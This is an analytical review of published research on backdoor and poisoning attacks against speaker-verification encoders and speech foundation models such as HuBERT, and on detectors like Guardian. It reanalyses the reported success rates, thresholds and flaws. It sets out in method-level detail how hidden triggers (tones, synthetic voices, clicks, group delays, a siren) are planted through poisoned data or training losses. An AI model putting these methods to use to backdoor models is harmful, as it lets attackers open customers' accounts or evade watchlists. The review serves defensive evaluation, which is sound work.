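In *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound*, Li, Ze and colleagues (2023) corrupt the template without touching any files. Their attacker plays an inaudible sound near the customer's device during enrolment, and the service later accepts both the customer and the attacker. They report that the attack worked on seven encoders, including ECAPA-TDNN and pyannote, another widely used public model. The attacker has to be near each victim during enrolment, so this attack is even harder to repeat on a large scale than intercepting files.

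### How Guardian looks for a second voice

Li and colleagues also built a detector, Guardian, which examines the embeddings of a new customer's enrolment recordings and estimates whether the recordings come from two people. Guardian is a separate neural network that runs after the encoder and works in four steps.

An attacker would target only a few accounts, so realistic training data for a detector would contain few attacked accounts. To collect more examples, the team trained several Deep Speaker models, attacked different accounts in each, and pooled the results. Using four models raised the ratio of attacked to normal accounts from 1:20 to 1:5.

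Guardian takes two 512-number embeddings from the same account, rescales the numbers, and arranges them in a 32-by-32 grid. The rows alternate between the two embeddings so that corresponding parts are next to each other.

Two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers turn the grid into a probability that the account was attacked. The convolutional layers' small filters cover neighbouring rows, so they can compare the two recordings directly.

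Any of the ten recordings might be the attacker's, so Guardian forms ten random pairs from them and gets a probability for each. It then finds the 11 known accounts with the most similar sets of probabilities and takes a majority vote among them.

The last step matters because a pair is informative only if it contains both voices. With five recordings from each person, 25 of the 45 possible pairs (56%) do. The chance that none of ten random pairs contains both voices is about 1 in 3,300. In the team's tests, using one pair instead of ten cut recall (the share of attacked accounts that the detector flags) from 95.2% to 45.8%. Using single embeddings instead of pairs cut it to 35.0%, and leaving out the pooled training examples cut it to 26.6%.

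When 5% of accounts were attacked, the full system classified 94.4% of accounts correctly, which the paper reports in round figures as 95%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 95% of accounts correctly. The version without pooled examples was more accurate, at 96.0%, but missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks.

The recall of 95.2% is more informative, together with the false positive rate (the share of normal accounts that Guardian flags), which was 5.7%. Both figures were better on a clean Deep Speaker:

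| Encoder and data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| Clean Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 98.1% | 3.1% |
| Poisoned VGG, LibriSpeech | 93.9% | 4.6% |
| Clean VGG, LibriSpeech | 93.9% | 3.6% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb | 83.1% | 13.5% |

Even the best of these would produce many false alarms. Suppose a bank enrols 100,000 customers and attackers interfere with 100 of the enrolments. At the rates for the clean Deep Speaker, Guardian would flag 98 of the attacked accounts and about 3,100 normal ones. The team proposes to suspend a flagged enrolment until a human expert investigates it, so the bank would investigate more than 30 honest customers for each attack it caught.

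Guardian is also weak against attackers who sound like the customer. The team set a threshold for the average cosine between an account's recordings that 95% of normal accounts would pass, then selected attackers whose voices were close enough to the victim's to pass too. Guardian caught 27% of these attackers. It caught 60% when the team instead selected attackers by how tightly the recordings clustered. Choosing an attacker of the same gender as the victim made almost no difference.

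A service could use that limit on the average cosine as a defence in its own right, with the encoder it already has. On Stan's figures, ten recordings of one person have an average pairwise cosine of 0.64. If five of the ten come from someone else, 20 of the 45 pairs still have a typical cosine of 0.64, but the other 25 have only 0.122, and the average falls to 0.35. That drop should be easy to detect with a clean encoder.

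The paper's main comparison doesn't include a simple check of whether the recordings within an account match each other. It compares Guardian with two conventional classifiers and a plain neural network, which classified about 52% to 64% of accounts correctly. All three process embeddings one at a time, and a single recording of the attacker is normal speech. The team also plotted the embeddings of all accounts together and saw no difference between attacked and normal ones, but such a plot can't show whether the recordings within one account match. Guardian may well be better than a simple consistency check, particularly when a poisoned encoder has made the embeddings of the attacker and the account owner more similar, but the published comparison doesn't establish this.

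Guardian flagged only 13.6% of accounts in which half the recordings were cloned copies of the customer's voice. DeepSonar, which looks for synthetic speech in the activity of the encoder's neurons, caught 93.9% of these accounts but only 5% of those that contained a real attacker's voice. A service that wanted to detect both kinds of attack would have to run both detectors.

### The re-tests at Deakin University

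In *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning* (2024), Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues re-tested Guardian's design at Deakin University in Australia. They used 2,334 LibriSpeech accounts with ten recordings each, set some speakers aside as attackers, and replaced five recordings in 5% of the remaining accounts. They trained on 80% of the accounts and tested on the rest, keeping the share of attacked accounts at 5% in both parts.

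Their own network resembles Guardian's, but its training is designed to keep it from learning to classify everything as normal. The training counts errors on the rare attacked accounts more heavily and penalises large network weights. The simpler of the network's two versions also has one block of convolutional layers instead of two. Its recall was 0.92, compared with 0.55 for Guardian's design.

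Those figures appear to describe single pairs of embeddings. A service has to decide about whole accounts, and recall was lower for every design once the team combined the ten pairs:

| Recall | Guardian's design | Deakin, one block | Deakin, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before combining pairs | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Whole accounts, Guardian's voting rule | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Whole accounts, Deakin's voting rule | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

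Deakin's voting rule adds artificial examples of attacked accounts so that normal accounts do not dominate the vote. Even with this rule, the better of the team's networks missed three in ten attacked accounts.

The two experiments trained the detector differently, which could explain the drop from Guardian's original 95%. The Deakin team deliberately trained on data in which only 5% of accounts were attacked. The Vanderbilt team had pooled attacked accounts from several encoders, which the Deakin team apparently did not do. Without pooling, Guardian's recall was also low in the original paper, at 26.6%. The re-test is therefore good evidence that Guardian depends on balanced training data, and weaker evidence that the complete method fails.

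The reported numbers also have problems. The first version of Mohammadi and colleagues' paper lists a false positive rate of 0.4% for Guardian's design. If 5% of the test cases were attacked, that rate and a recall of 0.55 would give an accuracy of about 97%, but the paper reports 89%. An accuracy of 89% would require about a quarter of the cases to be attacked. The test set is also small. Five percent of its roughly 420 accounts is 21, so the difference between 0.36 and 0.50 is about three accounts.

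Another part of the re-test varied the number of attackers. When they made up 0.1% of the speakers, or about two people, recall for whole accounts was 0.99. With 10%, or about 233 people, it was 0.50 under Guardian's voting rule and 0.68 under Deakin's. The team takes this as a sign that the method works best against a few attackers, which they consider the realistic case. But if two people supply all the inserted recordings, the same two voices probably occur in both the training and the test accounts, and the network may have learned to recognise them. A bank would face attackers whose voices were not in its detector's training data, so the result with many attackers is probably the better estimate of how the method would perform in practice.

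The group's next detector, described in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025), checks for both inserted recordings and hidden triggers. The researchers left 85% of the data untouched, reserved 5% as a source of attackers' voices, replaced half the recordings in another 5% of accounts, and added a trigger to the last 5%. The trigger raises the pitch of the speech and hides a short, high tone in it.

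The detector's first stage measures pitch and high-frequency energy to find triggered files. A network with three convolutional blocks then classifies pairs of Deep Speaker embeddings as legitimate, attacked or triggered, and a majority vote determines the result for the account. The detector places each recording in two pairs, whereas Guardian paired recordings at random.

On LibriSpeech, the detector found 95% of the accounts with inserted recordings, and 76% of the accounts it flagged had been attacked (its precision). On VoxCeleb, the figures were 94% and 68%. About a quarter to a third of the flagged accounts were therefore false alarms, even though attacks were far more common in the test than a bank would expect.

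The paper reports that the success rate of trigger attacks fell from 95–100% to 4–15%. The 95–100% figure comes from an earlier paper that used short spoken commands, so the two ranges come from different set-ups. The first stage also checks for the particular kind of sound that this trigger uses.

The Vanderbilt team replaced half the files in 5% or 10% of accounts, which is 2.5% or 5% of all files. The Deakin experiment likewise replaces half the files in 5% of accounts. Mohammadi and colleagues overstate the original assumption when they criticise Guardian for assuming that an attacker controls up to half of the training data.

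### Moving a detector to another encoder

If many services share an encoder, they could also share a detector. Both groups worked mainly with Deep Speaker. The Vanderbilt team's tests on VGG suggest that the method can work with a second encoder, but neither group trained a detector on one encoder's embeddings and tested it on another's.

Changing the encoder is likely to cause trouble for Guardian, because its grid depends on the individual numbers in each embedding. Applying the same rotation R to all of an encoder's embeddings leaves every cosine unchanged, because (Ra) · (Rb) = a · b, so the service makes exactly the same decisions. But the rotation changes the individual numbers, which makes Guardian's grid look completely different. Two separately trained encoders will usually arrange their numbers in unrelated ways, even if they are equally good at telling speakers apart. They may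 also output different quantities of numbers. SpeechBrain's ECAPA-TDNN outputs 192, so two of its embeddings would fill only 384 of the 1,024 cells in Guardian's grid.

Guardian may be less sensitive to this than the argument implies. The team trained its Deep Speaker models from different random starting weights and pooled their embeddings, so the detector's training data included several arrangements of the numbers. The detector may have learned to detect agreement between neighbouring rows, which would mean the same thing for any encoder with 512-number embeddings. Testing it on an encoder not used to produce the training examples would settle the question. A detector that used only the cosines between enrolment recordings would avoid most of the difficulty, though each encoder would still need its own cut-off.

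Services that use the same frozen encoder don't have this problem. Training a detector for them would also be easier than it was for the Vanderbilt team, because the defender can make as many attacked accounts as a balanced set needs by mixing any two people's recordings, without training another encoder. Training Guardian itself took about 25 minutes on one graphics card, and checking a new customer took a quarter of a second. But a service that had fine-tuned the shared encoder would need to test the detector again and perhaps retrain it.

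## Experiments that plant a hidden trigger in a speaker model

Replacing enrolment files gives an attacker access to one account at a time. An attacker who tampers with the encoder during training doesn't need to intercept enrolments, because every service that uses the encoder also makes its templates with it. However, the attacker doesn't know who the customers will be. A typical backdoor attack trains a classifier to respond to the trigger with one of the labels in its training data, but a bank's future customers are not among those labels.

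### Twenty tones for twenty groups of voices

The 2020 paper *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* gets around this by targeting groups of similar voices. The attacker runs a clean encoder on the training speech, averages each speaker's embeddings and sorts the speakers into 20 groups. The attacker then poisons 15% of each group's training data with that group's own trigger, a faint tone at a single frequency. An encoder trained on this data tends to place each tone near the voices of its group. A new customer's template will often lie near one of the groups, and that group's tone may pass for the customer's voice. The attacker can't tell which group that is, so they play all 20 tones.

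Using one tone for every speaker would be simpler, but it conflicts with the training, which is meant to push different speakers apart. If the same tone appears under every speaker's name, the encoder can't place it near all of them without also moving the speakers closer together. The paper also tested the single-tone version, using two older encoder designs, d-vector and x-vector. TIMIT is a collection of recordings of 630 Americans reading sentences.

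| Encoder and data | Clean equal error rate | One tone: attack success rate (equal error rate) | 20 tones: attack success rate (equal error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 0.0% (7.7%) | 63.5% (5.3%) |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 99.5% (21.1%) | 52.0% (13.0%) |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 0.0% (4.0%) | 47.3% (4.0%) |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 2.5% (19.7%) | 45.0% (15.7%) |

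The single tone worked in only one case, where it nearly doubled the encoder's error rate. Using twenty tones did less damage because each tone had to match only one group.

An attack counted as successful if any of the 20 tones passed, but few services would allow a caller 20 attempts. If exactly one tone works for each vulnerable customer, trying three tones at random would open about 3/20 of 63.5%, or roughly 10%, of the accounts. Using more groups raised the success rate but also required more attempts.

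The team tested each encoder on new speakers without training it further. A service that downloaded and froze such an encoder would therefore inherit the backdoor, as would one that trained its own encoder on the poisoned data. The attack may not work on larger datasets, though. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, write that the clustering method did not succeed on datasets as large as VoxCeleb2.

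### Using the attacker's own voice

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) used the attacker's voice as the trigger in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*. They trained their d-vector encoder with the GE2E loss, which is small when a recording's embedding is close to its own speaker's average embedding and far from the averages of the other speakers in the batch.

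Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of planting the backdoor. The first replaces some speakers' recordings with the attacker's, and it succeeded against only 10% to 36% of new speakers. They suggest that the loss pushes the attacker's recordings apart because they are labelled as different people. The second adds a term to the loss that pulls the attacker's embedding towards every speaker's average, and it succeeded in 75% to 92% of cases.

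The best version had a success rate of 92.0% on TIMIT, where the equal error rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, and 87.4% on VoxCeleb1, where it rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. The paper's text gives an equal error rate of 13.9% with the 87.4% success rate, but its results table lists 13.9% for a version with a success rate of 74.8%.

The attacker could try ten recordings against each customer, the same ten used in training, and needed only one to pass. A version built around a single recording still reached 87.8% on TIMIT and 83.1% on VoxCeleb1, so the extra attempts probably explain little of the success.

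The stronger attack changes the loss, which requires control of the training process. Someone who publishes a finished encoder can therefore carry it out, but someone who can only publish data cannot. A service that used the encoder as downloaded would inherit the backdoor.

### How MasterKey works

In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to open any account with one three-second recording. In their scenario, an attacker publishes either a poisoned dataset, perhaps with accents missing from services' own data, or an encoder already trained on such a dataset. Once a service adopts either one, the attacker calls, claims to be a customer and plays the trigger recording.

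To design the trigger, the attacker uses a surrogate encoder to compute an average embedding for each speaker in a public dataset. They then find the point with the smallest average distance to these embeddings, which is roughly their centre. A trigger placed there conflicts less with each speaker's label than one placed elsewhere. It also shifts a speaker's average embedding less when added to that speaker's recordings.

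A speech synthesiser turns this point into a recording of a voice speaking an ordinary phrase. The attacker adds the recording to every training speaker's files under that speaker's name, until it makes up 15% of the audio.

Guo and colleagues expected that a trigger matching most training speakers would also match new customers. To check this, they used a downloaded encoder to measure how close ten unseen speakers were to their nearest neighbours in a public dataset. The average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour was about 0.5 with 100 public speakers and above 0.7 with 900.

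For the main test, the team downloaded six encoders and fine-tuned them on poisoned speech from TIMIT and LibriSpeech. They then enrolled 310 speakers they had kept out of training, a fifth of those in each collection. Across the experiments, they poisoned 53 models: 12 to compare losses, 24 to vary the amount of poison, 12 to vary the share of speakers affected and 5 to vary the spoken phrase. An attack counted as successful if the trigger's cosine similarity to a speaker exceeded 0.75.

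The team fine-tuned each encoder in two ways, once with a verification loss that compares recordings and once with a loss that classifies speakers. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the equal error rate:

| Encoder | Unpoisoned | Poisoned, verification loss | Poisoned, classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% (4.75%) | 100% (5.67%) | 100% (10.6%) |
| VGG-M | 52.2% (9.37%) | 87.5% (8.46%) | 100% (11.2%) |
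| ResNet-50 | 4.68% (6.37%) | 78.3% (8.7%) | 75.5% (9.3%) |
| ResNet-34 | 0% (7.83%) | 72.4% (6.8%) | 74.1% (9.1%) |
| AERT | 0% (11.3%) | 77.8% (7.5%) | 72.1% (16.6%) |
| ECAPA | 64.1% (5.56%) | 79.6% (9.63%) | 70.7% (12.4%) |

The paper's abstract gives a 100% success rate at this level of poisoning, but only D-Vector and one version of VGG-M reached it. The other results ranged from 71% to 88%.

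On ECAPA, poisoning raised the trigger's success rate by only 7 to 16 percentage points over the clean encoder, and the equal error rate roughly doubled. On ResNet-34 and AERT, where the trigger matched nobody before poisoning, the backdoor clearly had an effect.

Three encoders had lower error rates after poisoning with the verification loss. Fine-tuning on speech from the same collections as the test speakers probably improved their accuracy, which could hide damage from the poisoning. The team did not fine-tune the encoders on clean speech for comparison, so the table can't show how much the backdoor itself reduced accuracy.

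The comparison with the clustering attack also has a problem. Guo and colleagues report reproducing that attack on LibriSpeech with a success rate of 52.0% and an equal error rate of 13.0%, but *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* gives exactly the same figures for VoxCeleb.

MasterKey comes close to testing a service that downloads a pretrained encoder and uses it unchanged. The speakers enrolled after the poisoning, and the encoder received no further training, so such a service would inherit whatever the trigger can do. The paper also proposes filtering suspicious recordings out of a dataset before training, but a service that downloads only the finished encoder has no dataset to filter. The researchers expect customers who enrolled before the poisoning to be vulnerable too, but they did not test this, and those customers' templates would come from the older encoder.

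### Does the trigger pass at a realistic threshold?

A cosine similarity that is high for one encoder can be ordinary for another. The x-vector encoder's threshold, for example, was 0.96. Guo and colleagues nevertheless used a threshold of 0.75 for all six encoders. SpeechBrain's default threshold for its ECAPA-TDNN is only 0.25, and MathWorks uses the same value with the same weights.

A threshold of 0.75 would be a poor choice for that encoder. In Stan's measurements, the cosine similarity between a customer's new recording and a template made from three of the same customer's other recordings is typically about 0.73, so the service would reject roughly half of genuine logins.

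The earlier bound on universal matches suggests that the ECAPA model in the MasterKey experiment was quite different from SpeechBrain's encoder. Before any poisoning, the trigger scored above 0.75 with 199 of the 310 speakers (64.1%). This is possible only if those 199 templates have an average cosine of at least 0.56 with each other. Even if all the other pairs averaged zero, the mean for the whole group would be 0.23, whereas Stan's figures imply about 0.16 for SpeechBrain's encoder. The same calculation for VGG-M, where the trigger matched 52.2% of speakers, also gives a mean of at least 0.56 among the matched speakers.

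Calibrating the threshold to each encoder could change the results in either direction. On an encoder like SpeechBrain's, where the bound is about 0.40, a well-placed average voice might be accepted as many different customers at the default threshold of 0.25, even without a backdoor. It would be accepted as far fewer at the stricter thresholds of 0.45 to 0.51 that Hwang and colleagues used.

If strangers already score high with each other, the threshold has to be higher, and the trigger may fail. One of the MasterKey experiments illustrates this. The team poisoned a GE2E encoder with datasets of different sizes and enrolled 921 LibriSpeech speakers, using three recordings for each:

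| Speakers in the poisoned dataset | Enrolled speakers matched by the trigger | Mean cosine with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 of 921 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 245 of 921 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 862 of 921 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 921 of 921 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 921 of 921 | 0.92 |

Matching all 921 speakers is weak evidence of a working backdoor, even though it makes the attack seem much stronger with a larger dataset. The speakers' templates have a mean cosine of 0.92 with the trigger, so their mean cosine with each other must be at least 0.92², or about 0.85. With this encoder, most strangers would probably score above 0.75 against each other's templates, and a service with that threshold would let them in without a trigger. A service would need a threshold well above 0.75 to tell its customers apart, and the trigger might not pass it. The team gives no equal error rate for this experiment.

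The D-Vector result raises the same doubt. At the highest level of poisoning, the trigger's median cosine similarity with the enrolled speakers was close to 1, so at least half of the speakers must have had nearly identical embeddings. Yet the equal error rate was only 5.67%. These figures can both be right if small differences between the embeddings still separate the speakers, but the service would then need a threshold close to 1, and it is unknown whether the trigger would pass at that threshold.

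Guo and colleagues could have answered the question by reporting the attack success rate at each encoder's equal-error threshold. The 2020 clustering experiments used a threshold based on the encoder's error rates, so their lower success rates are easier to interpret.

### Using less poison

The D-Vector attack needed a lot of poisoned training data. Its success rate fell from 100% to zero once the trigger made up less than 9% of the training audio. It also fell to zero when fewer than 75% of the training speakers had poisoned files, although the other encoders were less sensitive to this proportion.

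At the 0.75 threshold, the trigger still matched around 40% of speakers on ResNet-50 and AERT when it made up only 1% of the audio. Before poisoning, it had matched 4.68% on ResNet-50 and none on AERT.

The success rate on VGG-M varied between 43% and 87.5%. The paper counts VGG-M among three encoders that remained more than 40% vulnerable at 1% poison. However, the clean VGG-M already accepted the trigger for 52.2% of speakers, so some of the poisoned versions were less vulnerable than the original.

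The attacker doesn't have to replay the exact recording used in the poisoning. The team poisoned five D-Vector models with different phrases, and the attack's success rate was between 98.4% and 100%. They also tried four phrases on each of two poisoned models, and all four worked, with a median cosine of about 0.8 on the first model. The backdoor seems to respond more to the synthetic voice than to the words, so blocking one known recording would not stop the attack.

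### Playing the trigger through the air and over the phone

The team played the trigger through a loudspeaker and recorded it on an iPhone at distances of 0.2 to 1 metre. Most success rates on four poisoned encoders were above 80%, and distance made little difference.

A phone line removes high and low frequencies and adds noise, which can change the trigger's embedding. The team therefore simulated this distortion and used the distorted recording to poison the encoder. When the attacker plays the clean recording into a phone, the line distorts it into something close to what the encoder learned. Without this step, the attack was much less successful over the phone.

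The test used a real phone call but not a real authentication service. The team had no server connected to the phone network, so they treated the receiving end of the call as if it held the encoder. The paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a success rate of 80% on all six models in one paragraph and an average of over 60% in the next. The experiment shows that the trigger can survive a phone call, but it provides little evidence of how often the attack would work against a bank, which might use a different threshold and a separate detector for synthetic speech.

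### Clicks aimed at particular speakers

Fortier and colleagues used a separate trigger for each target speaker instead of one meant to match everyone. The triggers were clicks from objects such as pens and keyboards, each lasting about a fifth of a second. To attack one speaker, they took recordings from 100 or 250 other speakers, added a click to 20% of the segments, and relabelled those segments as the target's. They trained an ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb2, which is far larger than the datasets in the MasterKey experiments.

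Their figure of 50 speakers comes from identifying speakers who were in the training data. With one target, the click worked 97.49% of the time. With 50 targets, the average success rate was 60% to 69%, depending on how loud the clicks were, and the rates for individual targets ranged from 45.67% to 95.04%. Accuracy on clean speech fell by only about one percentage point.

One comparison supports the reasoning behind the clustering attack. With 20 targets and 20 different clicks, the average success rate was 75.40%. When all 20 targets shared one click, the rate fell to 5.08%, because the model's output was nearly always one of the other targets.

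The team then tested verification with 20 targets and a threshold set at the encoder's equal error rate. The customers were not in the training data, so each click could only move a recording towards a training speaker who sounded like the customer.

They first reused the encoder from the 20-target identification experiment and paired each target with the most similar of 1,211 enrolled speakers. These pairs had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.73, and most success rates were below 20%. They then made the test more favourable to the attack by choosing the 20 most similar pairs before poisoning the data. The cosine similarities of these pairs were 0.75 to 0.98. The success rate exceeded 90% for several pairs above 0.80, but some very similar pairs failed.

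The favourable test assumes that the attacker knows the victims in advance and can find training speakers who sound almost exactly like them. Most of the enrolled speakers had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 with their nearest training speaker. A similarity of 0.98 is so high that some of the best pairs could be the same celebrity in both collections, in which case the encoder had already been trained on the enrolled speaker's voice.

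Verification may be harder to attack than identification because it requires a close match, while identification only requires the target to score higher than the other training speakers. Suppose a clicked recording has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target, and the target has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the customer. If the remaining differences are unrelated, the recording's similarity with the customer is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

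A service that downloaded this encoder would also get its response to the clicks, since the team enrolled the new speakers without retraining the encoder. The response would mainly endanger customers who sound like one of the targets. The equal error rate rose only from 2.38% to 2.61% in the first test and to 2.55% in the second, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the backdoor.

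### Making one person hard to recognise

In *Ghost poisoning*, Mehlman and Narayanan (2026) altered speaker verification models so that they performed badly for one chosen person, the "ghost". They used contrastive learning, which trains a model by pulling some pairs of embeddings together and pushing others apart. On three popular models, the ghost's equal error rate rose by a factor of 10 or 20, while accuracy for other people stayed largely the same.

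An encoder with an equal error rate of 1% would have a rate of 10% to 20% for the ghost. That is still much better than guessing, so the encoder could still recognise the person, but less reliably. The attack would do little to help someone enter another person's account, but it could help a known fraudster avoid being identified by a bank that compares callers' voices with a watchlist.

The attack changes the model's weights, so it should also affect a service that downloaded and froze them. The ghost could benefit at every service that used the model, without playing a special sound or interfering with any enrolment. A developer's accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because the ghost's voice would almost certainly not be in the test set.

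### A delay as the trigger

In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a trigger that adds no sound. They pass speech through an all-pass filter, which leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged but delays some frequencies more than others. At the paper's settings, this delay, called the group delay, works out to about 12 milliseconds around 4,000 Hz and almost nothing at low frequencies.

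Filter-bank features discard the exact timing of the sound wave within a frame, but a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so a 12-millisecond delay can move some high-frequency energy into a later frame. An encoder such as ECAPA-TDNN probably detects the trigger from this shift.

Xiong and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training recordings and relabelled them as one target speaker. They tested three models on 251 speakers from each of two datasets, LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. The attack success rate ranged from 94.66% to 99.70%, with a mean of 97.00%. The trigger barely affected how well a speech recogniser transcribed the recordings.

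The trigger also worked when it was played through a smartphone and recorded one metre away. The success rate was 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN and 99.0% on x-vector, but 78.0% on RawNet3, which works directly on the sound wave.

The results for speech limited to telephone frequencies are harder to interpret. Filtering out everything above 3,400 Hz removes the frequencies that the trigger delays most, yet the attack still succeeded on ECAPA-TDNN 98.92% of the time. In another test, moving the centre of the delay from 4,000 to 3,500 Hz cut the success rate to 0.90%. The model may have assigned much of the filtered speech to the target speaker whether or not it contained the trigger. Its accuracy on filtered clean speech was only 13.59%. The team could have checked this by counting how often filtered speech without the trigger was assigned to the target.

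In all of these tests, the model identified speakers from its training data. Xiong and colleagues did not test new customers or a service that reuses the encoder for verification. Such a service would discard the final layer, which classifies speech among the 251 training speakers, but the encoder might still move filtered speech towards the target speaker's embedding. If it did, the results of Fortier and colleagues suggest that the attack would mainly threaten customers who sound like that speaker.

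Fine-tuning the encoder might not remove the backdoor. The team fine-tuned the poisoned ECAPA-TDNN for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training recordings, and the attack success rate hardly changed. A service that fine-tuned the encoder on its own customers' phone calls instead of the original training data could get a different result.

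## Experiments on general speech models that speaker verification inherits

Speaker encoders built on WavLM get their input from a general-purpose speech model. An attacker who tampers with that model can affect speaker verification without knowing that anyone will use the model for it. A bank's transcription software might also use the same tampered model, so one sound could disrupt both transcription and speaker verification.

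### How HuBERT and WavLM learn

WavLM builds on the design of HuBERT, an earlier general speech model. Both learn from recordings that have no transcripts or speaker labels. According to *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), HuBERT's developers first sort short pieces of speech into clusters of similar sounds, and each piece's cluster becomes its label. They then hide parts of a recording and train the model to predict the labels of the hidden parts from the surrounding speech. After the first round, they sort the pieces again using numbers the model computes internally, which gives new labels for a second round.

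For each hidden piece, the model outputs a vector o. Every cluster c has its own vector e(c), and a matrix A converts o into a form that can be compared with it. The model gives cluster c the probability

p(c) = exp(cos(Ao, e(c)) / 0.1) / Σ exp(cos(Ao, e(k)) / 0.1)

where the sum runs over all clusters k. If there were only two clusters, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, the first would get a probability of about 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable.

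WavLM's developers mixed noise or a second talker into a fifth of the recordings, but the labels still came from the original speech. The model therefore has to separate the main speaker from everything else, which probably helps it with speaker tasks.

### One model for many tasks

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, introduced a benchmark that tests how well one general model serves many tasks. The model stays frozen, and each task gets its own small network. Different layers of the model hold different information, so the small network receives a weighted sum of their outputs. For a model with 12 layers, plus the input to the first, this is

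h = w₀h₀ + w₁h₁ + … + w₁₂h₁₂

and training chooses the weights w. Chen and colleagues found that speaker tasks relied mostly on the lower layers of the 12-layer models, while transcription relied on the upper ones.

For speaker verification, SUPERB trains an x-vector network on top of the frozen model and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. With the 12-layer HuBERT, this gives an equal error rate of 5.11%. Chen and colleagues got 0.99% from the same model by training an ECAPA-TDNN on top of the frozen model for 20 passes through a larger set of recordings, then training both together for five more. A service provider seeking a low error rate would therefore have good reason to change the general model's weights.

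*Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021) describes attacks on two shared speech models, HuBERT and a similar one, made without access to the networks built on top of them. A newer attack, FAB, changes the shared model itself.

### How FAB works

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) describes an attacker who downloads a clean model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result. Developers then build their own systems on it. The systems work normally until the attacker plays an ordinary sound, such as a siren, near the microphone.

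To plant the backdoor, the team made one pass through about 115 hours of speech, none of it from the model's original training data. Each clean recording had a copy with the siren added at a random point. Training minimised a loss with two parts:

L = 1,000 × L_back + L_benign

The first part, L_back, applies to the copies with the siren. It measures the cosine distance between one layer's output and a fixed vector whose entries are all 1. As this distance shrinks, the layer produces nearly the same output whoever is speaking and whatever they say, so later layers receive little information about either.

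The second part, L_benign, applies to the clean recordings and preserves the model's normal abilities. It is the same kind of loss HuBERT's developers used, based on predicting hidden labels. Developers often keep the cluster vectors and the matrix A private, so Yun and colleagues made new clusters from the downloaded model's outputs and left out A. Giving the attacker the original cluster vectors and A made the attack only slightly stronger.

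### Why the attack targets the fourth layer

Changing only the last layer would leave the earlier layers intact, and a speaker network that uses a weighted sum could still get its information from them. Changing an earlier layer also affects every layer after it. The team compared several choices on HuBERT:

| Layer changed | Word error rate with siren | Speaker verification equal error rate with siren | Speaker identification accuracy without siren |
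|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 7.0% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 31.3% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 13.8% | 74.0% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 10.5% | 71.3% |
| 12 | 96.2% | 7.3% | 76.1% |

Attacking the last layer ruined transcription but barely affected speaker verification, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that speaker information is mostly in the lower layers. Layers 1 and 2 were poor choices because attacking them cut speaker identification accuracy on clean speech from 81.9% to about 33%, a drop that would make a developer suspicious. Attacking layer 4 did the most damage with the siren while keeping most of the normal accuracy.

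The attack failed almost completely on layer 3 but worked on the layers on either side. The team doesn't explain this. The outcome may depend partly on chance during training. If so, the smaller differences between layers mean little.

### Results on nine tasks

With the backdoor in layer 4 of HuBERT, the siren disrupted all nine tasks:

| Task and measure | Original model | Original model, siren | Tampered model | Tampered model, siren |
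|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Phoneme recognition, error rate | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Intent classification, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Translation into German, BLEU quality score | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
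| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Working out who spoke when, error rate | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |

The siren did little harm to the original model, so the damage came from the backdoor. Without the siren, the tampered model was slightly better at speaker verification than the original, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

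Speaker verification held up better than speech recognition, so the headline result for speech recognition overstates the threat to verification. The equal error rate for verification was 31.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the embeddings still contained some information about the speaker. Other sounds did less damage to verification, with equal error rates of 19.1% for a flute, 16.0% for an oboe and 15.6% for a barking dog, although all three still raised the word error rate for speech recognition to at least 96%.

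These tests used speech 10 decibels louder than the trigger. When the trigger was a siren 20 decibels quieter than the speech, the equal error rate was 21.3% and the word error rate was 53.7%.

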